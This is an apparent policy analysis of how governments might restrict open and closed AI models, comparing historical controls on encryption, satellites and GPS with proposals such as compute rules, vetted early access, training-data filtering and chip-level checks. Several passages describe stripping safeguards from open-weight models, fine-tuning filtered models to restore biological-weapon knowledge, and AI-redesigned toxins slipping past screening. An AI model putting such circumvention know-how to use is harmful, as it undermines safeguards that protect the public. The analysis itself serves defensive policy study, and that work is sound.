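Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. The block is the closest precedent for suddenly losing access to an AI model, and economists have reached three different conclusions about its effects.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The drop was small in absolute terms because these programmers released software on only about 2.4% of days. Broader measures of their output did not fall significantly.

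Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 programmers for four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that projects keep on file. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and projects accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers, which beginners were slow to notice. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

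*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners, who gained the most output from having ChatGPT. Experienced programmers gained more in learning and collaboration. The study followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Once it returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

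The longer study is probably the better guide to lasting effects, because four days is too short to finish much software. But a longer period also includes more unrelated differences between countries, such as Italy's public holiday on 25 April, which France doesn't share. The safest reading is that the ban had a small, possibly negative effect on output. All of these figures measure how much programmers did, not how original or valuable their work was.

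The ban was also easy to get around. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. The small effect is consistent with what Hua found when programmers lost Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8. It is little evidence of what happens when a restriction leaves people with no good alternative.

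Researchers also got around OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT. The company barred users in countries including China, Russia and Iran, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by looking for words it uses often, such as "delve". They estimated that by August 2023 authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and that use was 7.7% higher in the barred countries.

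More than 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, where many scientists want help with English. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and ChatGPT use was still higher in the barred ones. Chinese substitutes are unlikely to explain the gap, because it appeared before Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public. The restriction evidently failed to keep ChatGPT from scientists who wanted it, so it probably did little harm to their work. A similar restriction could still do harm elsewhere if evasion were expensive or only some people could manage it.

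### American exporters

Studies of export controls measure the cost to suppliers more directly. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US controls. The companies stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to replace them at home or in friendly countries. The paper estimates that the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. The average affected supplier lost $857 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*.

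The controls also affected trade they were not meant to stop. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the same research, found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers the controls did not target and less willing to take on new ones, because a harmless customer might resell the technology to a restricted one. A company that hosts AI models could easily drop or turn away a customer in Singapore if it couldn't tell whether the customer had a Chinese parent company.

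A fall in market value shows that investors expect lower profits, which may leave less money for research, but it does not by itself show a fall in innovation. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's co-authors, accepts that controls reduce sales but argues that a company's position relative to foreign competitors matters more. It adds that controls can improve that position only if they also block supplies from outside the United States.

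Patents are a rough measure of innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields US restrictions covered, compared with other fields. Companies mostly patent in China to protect their sales there, so the fall could reflect a lost market more than fewer inventions. The study also suggests that Chinese companies that had relied on the American market lost some of their incentive to innovate, which is evidence against the idea that restrictions simply push the targeted country to innovate more.

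*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also finds that the 2014 restrictions on Russia made American companies less likely to export the targeted goods there. These results are more relevant to closed models than to open ones, because Anthropic loses revenue when it has to turn away a foreign customer, while a company that gives its weights away does not lose a sale.

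### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is the precedent that opponents of AI controls mention most, and it resembles open weights more closely than mice or satellites do. Until the end of 1996, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. Companies could usually export weaker products, which in practice meant those with secret keys of no more than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

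The weak encryption allowed for export was soon broken. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days. In early 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

People who wanted strong encryption could get it despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The controls did not apply to printed books, so supporters later published PGP's code in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

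Some business also moved abroad. American rules encouraged innovation at the South African company Thawte, which began by selling web servers with full-strength encryption to customers whom American companies could not supply. Thawte went on to issue the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the American company VeriSign bought it at the end of 1999 for about $575 million.

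The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. The appeals court then withdrew their decision so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, so it is a weaker precedent than people often suggest, including for model weights.

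The Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it began letting companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly after emailing the government its web address. Since 2021, code that uses standard methods has not required the email. The remaining duty to report unusual encryption imposes very little on most open-source programmers.

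From the government's point of view, the controls partly worked. Most people use whatever comes with their software, so for several years most foreign users of American browsers had encryption that an intelligence agency could break. Those who cared enough to install PGP avoided the restriction. It therefore worked best on people who weren't trying to hide anything, just as the restrictions in Commey's model delay hospitals for longer than spies.

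The export restrictions on encryption also did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it, which exposed Americans as much as anyone else. A government that asked AI developers to publish deliberately weakened models for foreigners might create a similar problem, since those models could remain in use for years.

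### Communications satellites

Satellites are much harder to copy than software, and the controls on them had a more lasting effect. In 1996 the United States finished moving commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible system. Then a congressional investigation concluded that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped China understand why its rockets kept failing, knowledge that could also improve its missiles. Congress returned the satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999.

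Exporters again needed State Department permission for satellites, their parts and many technical conversations, even with customers in Britain or Canada. A European satellite with one controlled American part needed permission too. This gave Washington a veto over other countries' products and foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of such parts and launched several on Chinese rockets.

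According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers blamed the export rules. Their trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, estimated that the rules caused about $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009.

The decline may have had causes other than the rules. The telecommunications crash reduced demand just after the rules took effect, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving with government support. Only about 20 large satellites are ordered worldwide each year, so a single order accounts for about five percentage points of market share by number. In a 2007 government survey, space companies attributed only about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. That is a significant sum for small parts suppliers, but less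 than a third of the yearly loss implied by the trade group's estimate. The controls probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has established how much.

The satellite restrictions did achieve their narrowest aim, which was to stop American satellites from flying on Chinese rockets. Replacing every American part was evidently difficult, since even the satellites that Thales advertised as free of controlled parts turned out to contain some. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unauthorised exports, which included components for such satellites.

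The 2014 reform made the rules more selective. It returned most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list, which made trade with allies easier, while Congress kept the ban on sales to China. American satellite makers have done well since then, but the reform cannot be credited with much of that, because SpaceX also made launches cheap and mass-produced satellites. The reform is better evidence that a government can relax a control for allies while keeping it for an adversary, at least when the product is large, expensive and easy to identify.

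### Satellite navigation

The US Air Force built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let everyone use it, but for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times as accurate. The United States could still block the signal in a region during a war.

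That possibility was one reason Europe built its own system, Galileo. European leaders did not want their transport networks to depend on a foreign military, and they also wanted a share of the market for equipment and services. The civilian signal had improved nearly two years before the European Union approved the project in 2002, but the fear of losing access to it remained.

China's motives for building BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, are harder to establish. The government approved the project in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis that is often said to have prompted it. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that two missiles went astray during the crisis because the United States had interfered with GPS. At most, the episode made an existing project more urgent. China also joined Galileo, Europe's system, in 2003, then concentrated on BeiDou when the Europeans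 kept it out of the most sensitive work.

This is the best precedent for the fear that an unreliable supplier creates its own competitors, but those competitors took a long time to arrive. Galileo began its first services in 2016 and BeiDou completed global coverage in 2020, each after billions in public spending. By contrast, customers who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to another model the same day.

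The rivalry did not obviously slow innovation either. A modern phone combines signals from several systems and finds its position more reliably than it could with GPS alone. But the United States lost influence, and taxpayers elsewhere paid for satellites that partly duplicated American ones.

### What made controls hold

| Control | What it had to stop | Other suppliers | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
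| Celera's data terms, 2001–2003 | Unlicensed commercial use of gene data | A public project, due to finish by 2003 | Until the public project caught up |
| Encryption, to 2000 | Copying of software | Hundreds of foreign products | Poorly against determined users, better in mass-market software |
| Satellites, from 1999 | Shipment of large machines and specialist parts | A few, mostly European | Well against China, at some cost in sales to allies |
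| Military GPS signal | Use without secret keys | None of similar quality for decades | Well |

Physical form matters mainly because it slows copying. An inspector can stop a satellite at a port, and somebody who steals one part still can't build the rest. Anyone with one copy of the encryption program PGP could quickly make a thousand more. Physical goods do sometimes get past controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up in 2025. But smugglers have to obtain every chip they supply, while a single leaked set of model weights can be copied for everyone.

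The military GPS signal is an exception, because anyone under the satellites can receive it. The United States protects it with secret keys, which it gives only to its own forces and approved allies in controlled receivers. A closed AI model is roughly similar, with its weights as the secret. Publishing the weights is like publishing the keys, except that a developer can't revoke published weights the way the Air Force can change its keys.

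A control deprives its target of a technology only if there are no other suppliers or allied governments agree to restrict them too. A control on the most advanced chipmaking machines, for instance, needs the cooperation of one Dutch company and its government. The United States never got comparable cooperation on encryption. Thirty-three countries agreed in 1998 to control mass-market products with keys over 64 bits, but they enforced this unevenly and gave it up two years later. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) warned that there were fewer and fewer opportunities for effective controls as technical knowledge spread and China caught up.

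This condition is unusually hard to meet for AI models. In the satellite case, the alternative suppliers were mostly European allies, whom Washington could at least try to persuade. The best open-weight models come from China, so no agreement among allies can keep the Chinese army from using Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agreement could still help keep China from getting a capability that no Chinese model has yet. It could also help keep models from criminals and smaller states if China restricted its models too.

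Clear scope does more to limit a control's side effects than to make the control effective. The 40-bit limit was easy to apply, since anyone could count the bits in a key. Key length also corresponded closely to how hard a message was to break. No one can claim as close a link between training computation and the danger of an AI model. But the limit was badly chosen and left ordinary people with encryption that a student could break. The satellite rules, by contrast, covered so many parts and conversations that companies had to seek permission for harmless work with allies, and foreign manufacturers avoided American parts altogether.

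### Where AI models differ

The comparison with encryption supports openness less than it first appears to, because strong encryption ran on an ordinary home computer, while a very large model needs dozens of expensive chips. Gomes cites research that found public cloud services with suitable chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had nearly as many cloud regions with such chips as the rest of the world combined. A government that can't control the weights may therefore still have some control over who runs them at scale.

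Creating a competitive AI model is also harder than writing encryption software. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and small companies in dozens of countries could write similar products. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of building the most advanced AI models grows two to three and a half times each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for them. With so few possible suppliers, AI development looks more like satellite manufacturing than encryption. The resemblance ends when a supplier publishes its model's weights, because other countries then no longer need to build their own model.

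AI also poses a different danger from encryption. Governments restricted encryption because it stopped them from reading messages. Encryption could hide a crime, but an AI model could help someone commit one, such as breaking into a hospital's network. If an AI control fails, the harm could therefore be greater, which gives governments a better reason to accept some lost innovation but doesn't make the control more likely to work.

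The need for chips may also limit the use of large models only temporarily. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Most of the drop came from smaller, more efficient models and better hardware, which adversaries can also get. If the trend continues, a small criminal group that can't afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro today may be able to run an equally capable model in a year or two.

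## Narrower controls and other alternatives, with the evidence for each

Controls on satellites held better than controls on encryption because satellites are hard to copy and few countries can build them. Published weights are easy to copy, so several alternatives would control something scarcer, such as weights that are still private, the chips that run large models or early access to a new model. Other proposals would change a model before its release, or limit the harm from dangerous abilities on the assumption that these will spread.

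### Controls before and after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The available chokepoints change over a model's life. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a government can require a licence for every copy that leaves the country. When the developer sells access, a government can order it to close particular accounts. After publication, a government can still regulate download sites, hosting companies and the owners of large computing clusters.

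Controls on private weights burden only the few companies that train leading models and don't affect users of open models. But the United States no longer has a standing control of this kind, even on paper. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote computing also rescinded most of the January 2025 framework, including its export classification for model weights. Commerce can still send a company a letter, as it did to Anthropic, but developers have no published rule to plan around.

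Governments could also control a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that debates about chips and weights have obscured how export law applies to what models write. Such a control could cover instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen while leaving harmless answers, such as help with a tax return, unrestricted. But Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a developer that hires a foreign expert to check a model's dangerous answers might need a licence before the expert could read them, even in the developer's own office.

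The main objection to controls before publication is that they bind only a country's own companies. Such controls can still protect the lead that closed American models have over open ones, but only while that lead lasts.

### Restricting computing power instead of models

The November rule restricts computing power instead of particular models, though it exempts commercial recommender systems. Export rules previously mostly didn't cover rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence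 Technology* (2026), from the bureau itself, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls this way.

An exporter of chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

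Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, and covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

A limit of this size hinders training more than use. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could match the estimated training computation of Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. The same chips could run perhaps eleven copies of Kimi K3, if the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for each copy are similarly powerful. A Chinese company could apparently run more copies in other data centres, as long as nobody linked the data centres together.

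Chip export controls also burden some people with no connection to China. BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian university will therefore need a licence to buy a cluster of these chips for adapting an open model, while an American cloud company in the same city will not.

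Nobody has had time to measure the rule's effects. The case for it depends on American companies' dominance of the market. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, reports that US firms accounted for 96% of global AI computing capacity in late 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67%. Those figures appear to count capacity by chip supplier rather than by who owns or rents the chips, so they indicate how much Washington could control at the point of sale, not how much it controls now.

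Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that laboratories such as DeepSeek have adapted to their shortage of chips. But it accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends pairing them with domestic investment.

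### Giving vetted defenders a model first

The best-known programme of vetted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. The company thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, lets individual security workers apply and prove their identity, so they don't need to work for a well-known organisation.

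A developer can also release one model in two versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) writes that Fable's safeguards briefly seemed to offer a safe way to give the public some of the Mythos models' powerful abilities.

Vetted defenders find and repair flaws. In April, a single release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But when Anthropic announced Glasswing, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Many were new discoveries, so the figure would have improved later, but it suggests that defenders were finding flaws much faster than they could repair them. Publishing fixes also carries a risk, since GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

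Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving attackers and defenders a model at the same time is a bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Landolt and colleagues' simulations support this. On this view, a programme that gives defenders early access is useful only if its members fix things that other people depend on. Early access for a Linux kernel maintainer would help protect millions of people, while early access for a bank that secures only its own network would benefit just the bank.

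Early access mostly burdens those left out, who tend to be small organisations and foreigners. A hospital with a two-person security team, for example, was unlikely to become a Glasswing partner. Identity checks like OpenAI's let in more such users, but they don't show what a user intends to do. The hospital may still benefit without joining, because it receives the patches that others write.

In the complete version of the proposal, the developer would publish the weights once defenders had finished. No leading developer appears to have tried this. Moonshot has come closest, by opening Kimi K3 to customers eleven days before its deadline for publishing the weights, but attackers could become customers too. It could instead give the model to the maintainers of widely used software a month early, with little harm to anyone who was going to download it anyway. Moonshot would risk Z.ai publishing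 something better during that month.

### Testing models one at a time

Several proposals would assess open models individually. A Just Security article recommends this approach instead of export controls on open models, which it argues would force developers to check the identity of anyone who wants the weights. It says this would end open access and slow American innovation without addressing domestic misuse. Özcan and colleagues would use a risk assessment to determine how openly a developer releases a model, rather than simply choosing between open and closed.

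In 2024, Johns Hopkins University told the government that any control on open weights should address only high-consequence threats, such as biological ones, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). The university did not recommend such a control at the time, but thought the government should have one ready.

A decision about whether to publish a single model burdens only its publisher and the people waiting for it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show that a developer can run a serious assessment before publishing. But careless developers can still publish while careful ones wait, and no capability threshold yet exists for deciding when to withhold a model. Biology is the best place to start because a restriction there would affect few legitimate users.

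### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so that removing the model's safeguards exposes little that is dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and in one version of the filter an AI classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

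The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology, and their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training.

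The attack used very little computing power, though. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100. The main obstacle for an attacker is therefore collecting the right text, and a state laboratory may already have it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering probably does more to stop amateurs than governments, which fits the finding in Commey's simulations that less capable attackers matter a great deal.

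Later work on filtering is more encouraging for knowledge than for skills. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. But even these had under two billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

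Moonshot tried filtering out security material at that scale, but this made the released Kimi K3.1 Pro only somewhat worse at hacking. A model can be useful for nearly everything without knowing how to make a biological virus more contagious, but hacking is probably harder to remove because it builds on ordinary programming, which every developer wants to keep.

Biological filtering most hurts people who study pathogens for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. They can make up some of the loss by giving the model relevant papers, though an attacker with the same papers can do so too. A government might offer approved laboratories an unfiltered version on a secure server. Unlike licensing, filtering works on every copy of the model in every country. But each developer has to choose to do it, and people can still use older, unfiltered models.

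### Duties on developers and hosts

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. A related Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. These rules would not penalize a model merely for being open or Chinese.

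The EU's AI Act already does something similar. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below this threshold, but European officials can also designate models individually.

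For an open model, a duty to reduce risk can turn into a ban. If a model can help build a biological weapon and users can remove its safeguards in an afternoon, the developer may have no way to make it safe enough to publish. It would have to retrain the model on filtered data or keep the weights private. MacCarthy's approach would still be narrower than banning all open or all Chinese models, because it would block only those that remained too risky. The law would also need a way to reach foreign developers who ignore it, most likely through the companies that host their models.

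Companies that host models can see what their customers do. Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse, and Anthropic's discovery of the 2025 espionage campaign supports this. A law could require hosts of the largest models to identify their biggest customers, keep logs for a time and respond to reports of abuse. It could also require download sites to remove a file after a court order, though that would not affect copies elsewhere.

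Liability would be less selective. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) discusses the reported plan to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many hosts would probably drop those models, since they earn little from each customer and could lose a lot in one lawsuit. Start-ups that use Chinese models would then have to switch models or run the weights themselves, with no host to notice misuse. Fewer hosts would drop the models if they were liable only for ignoring clear signs of abuse, because a careful host could keep offering them.

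An attacker with enough chips can avoid all host duties by running the model privately. Fewer people can do that with very large models, so the duties would catch some criminals as long as the best open models remain expensive to run. Small models are easier to run privately, so a duty that covered every host of every model would mostly produce paperwork.

### Licensing and the First Amendment

Some proposals would go further and let the government block a model. Rozenshtein reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for such a power over models that outside testers find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would in effect need a licence to publish a model, which in the United States may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that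 require official permission before someone speaks.

The judges in Bernstein's encryption case treated source code as speech, but one Lawfare essay distinguishes weights from source code, which programmers write in a language that people can read. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns what they do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protecting weights as speech.

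Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that it has a compelling reason for a restriction and that no milder measure would work. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still regard limits on open release as a prior restraint.

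The argument from function is more convincing, since people download weights to run them rather than read them. But it is far from certain to succeed in court. A court might also strike down a licensing law that gives officials too much discretion, even if the court is unsure whether weights are speech. That uncertainty supports Vagle's case for building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime.

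The Supreme Court described protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed period and, to keep a film off the screen, had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. Under a similar rule for weights, Commerce might have 30 days to object to a release. The developer could publish if Commerce did nothing, but if Commerce objected, it would have to show a judge test results for that particular model. Other free-speech cases require the law to give officials definite standards, so the rule would have to define "dangerous".

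The June order to Anthropic had none of these protections, and its critics have proposed similar ones for closed models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The Center for American Progress accepts temporary restrictions but wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

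The Atlantic Council also points out that, in any regime that relies on cooperation, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can trigger enforcement. The criteria for a review therefore shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

These protections would slow officials down, which could be dangerous if a model did help people make weapons. But a judge can act within a day in an emergency, and for open weights the decision mainly needs to come before publication. A short automatic delay with a firm deadline would allow time for that decision without giving officials an indefinite veto.

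A ban on Americans downloading Chinese weights would also raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment protects the right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, relying on concerns about the collection of Americans' data. A ban on hosted Chinese services that collect such data would be easier to defend on that ground than a ban on weights, which people can run on a machine with no connection to China.

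### Controls built into chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes proposes governing AI through hardware, since chips remain scarce and traceable after weights become public. The proposals range from chips that report their location to chips that cannot run certain tasks without permission.

Location reporting is the most developed idea. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast proves that the chip isn't in mainland China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. Somebody could also defeat the check by extracting the key and putting it in another machine.

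Nvidia built optional location-checking software in late 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. These checks could help curb smuggling, but they would not help enforce the November rule, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip that is in Malaysia, where it is allowed to be.

Checking what a chip is running is much harder. A chip could compare the weights it loads with the fingerprint of a banned model, but changing a single weight changes an ordinary fingerprint, so an altered copy would pass. A chip that runs only approved models would stop any student from running an unregistered experiment, and would hurt innovation more than most of the restrictions it might replace. Researchers have proposed ways to verify large training runs, but these are mostly designs and early prototypes,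 and the millions of chips already in use would lack them.

Buyers may also refuse chips that somebody else can monitor or disable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Controls in American chips could give foreign customers another reason to buy from Huawei. Location checks that reveal only a rough distance are less likely to deter buyers, so they seem worth testing first.

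### Supporting open models and public defences

The remaining proposals are based on the expectation that capable models will spread. Some involve funding domestic open models to give developers an alternative to Chinese ones. Sharma compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier strategy in telecommunications, in which the supplier profits from customers' dependence on related products and services. An American or European open model would reduce that dependence, and start-ups that prefer Qwen could still use it.

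Public funding for open models has been small so far. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years for fully open models, which are released with their training data and code. That is useful for research but modest compared with the cost of a leading commercial model. A model a year behind the leading ones would still serve many scientists, and publishing it would add little risk because stronger models would already be available. Funders can also set conditions, such as data filtering and worst-case tests, which makes funding one of the few ways to influence open release without restricting it.

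One objection to a public model is that taxpayers would be helping to spread dangerous abilities, including to adversaries. This objection would be serious if the model led the world at hacking, but weak if it were comparable to models China has already published.

Public money can also strengthen defences directly. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost per task was about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find and fix than natural ones, but the result suggests that AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. Stout favours keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

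In biology, the best place for controls may be the laboratory supply chain, because a person with dangerous instructions still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the team and the software's makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. An attacker might still get one of the other 3% past the software. An attacker might also order from a company that doesn't screen, so screening works best when every supplier has to do it.

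These defences cost taxpayers and suppliers money but leave developers free to use any model. They protect against attackers using any model, including stolen and foreign ones. But they can be slow to introduce. Replacing a water company's old control systems can take years, whereas an export order can take effect in an evening.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
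|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on private weights | A few leading developers | Closed models still lead by some months | No effect on foreign developers or published weights |
| November 2026 computing rule | Data centres, and chip buyers in five added countries | Chip shortages at Chinese laboratories | Allows use of existing models below a generous limit |
| Vetted early access | Defenders left out | Hundreds of flaws fixed in Firefox | Repairs lag behind discovery |
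| Model-by-model testing | Publishers and waiting users | OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss | No agreed threshold, and developers elsewhere can ignore it |
| Training-data filtering | Researchers in the filtered field | *Deep Ignorance* | Weaker for hacking, and users can supply the missing text |
| Duties on hosts | Hosts and their customers | Anthropic's detection of an espionage campaign | Attackers can run models privately |
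| Licence to publish | Publishers of the most capable models | None for open weights | Uncertain legality, and no reach abroad |
| Controls built into chips | Chipmakers and buyers | Working location checks | Cannot yet recognise a dangerous model |
| Public open models | Taxpayers | Strong demand for open models | Funding is small beside commercial budgets |
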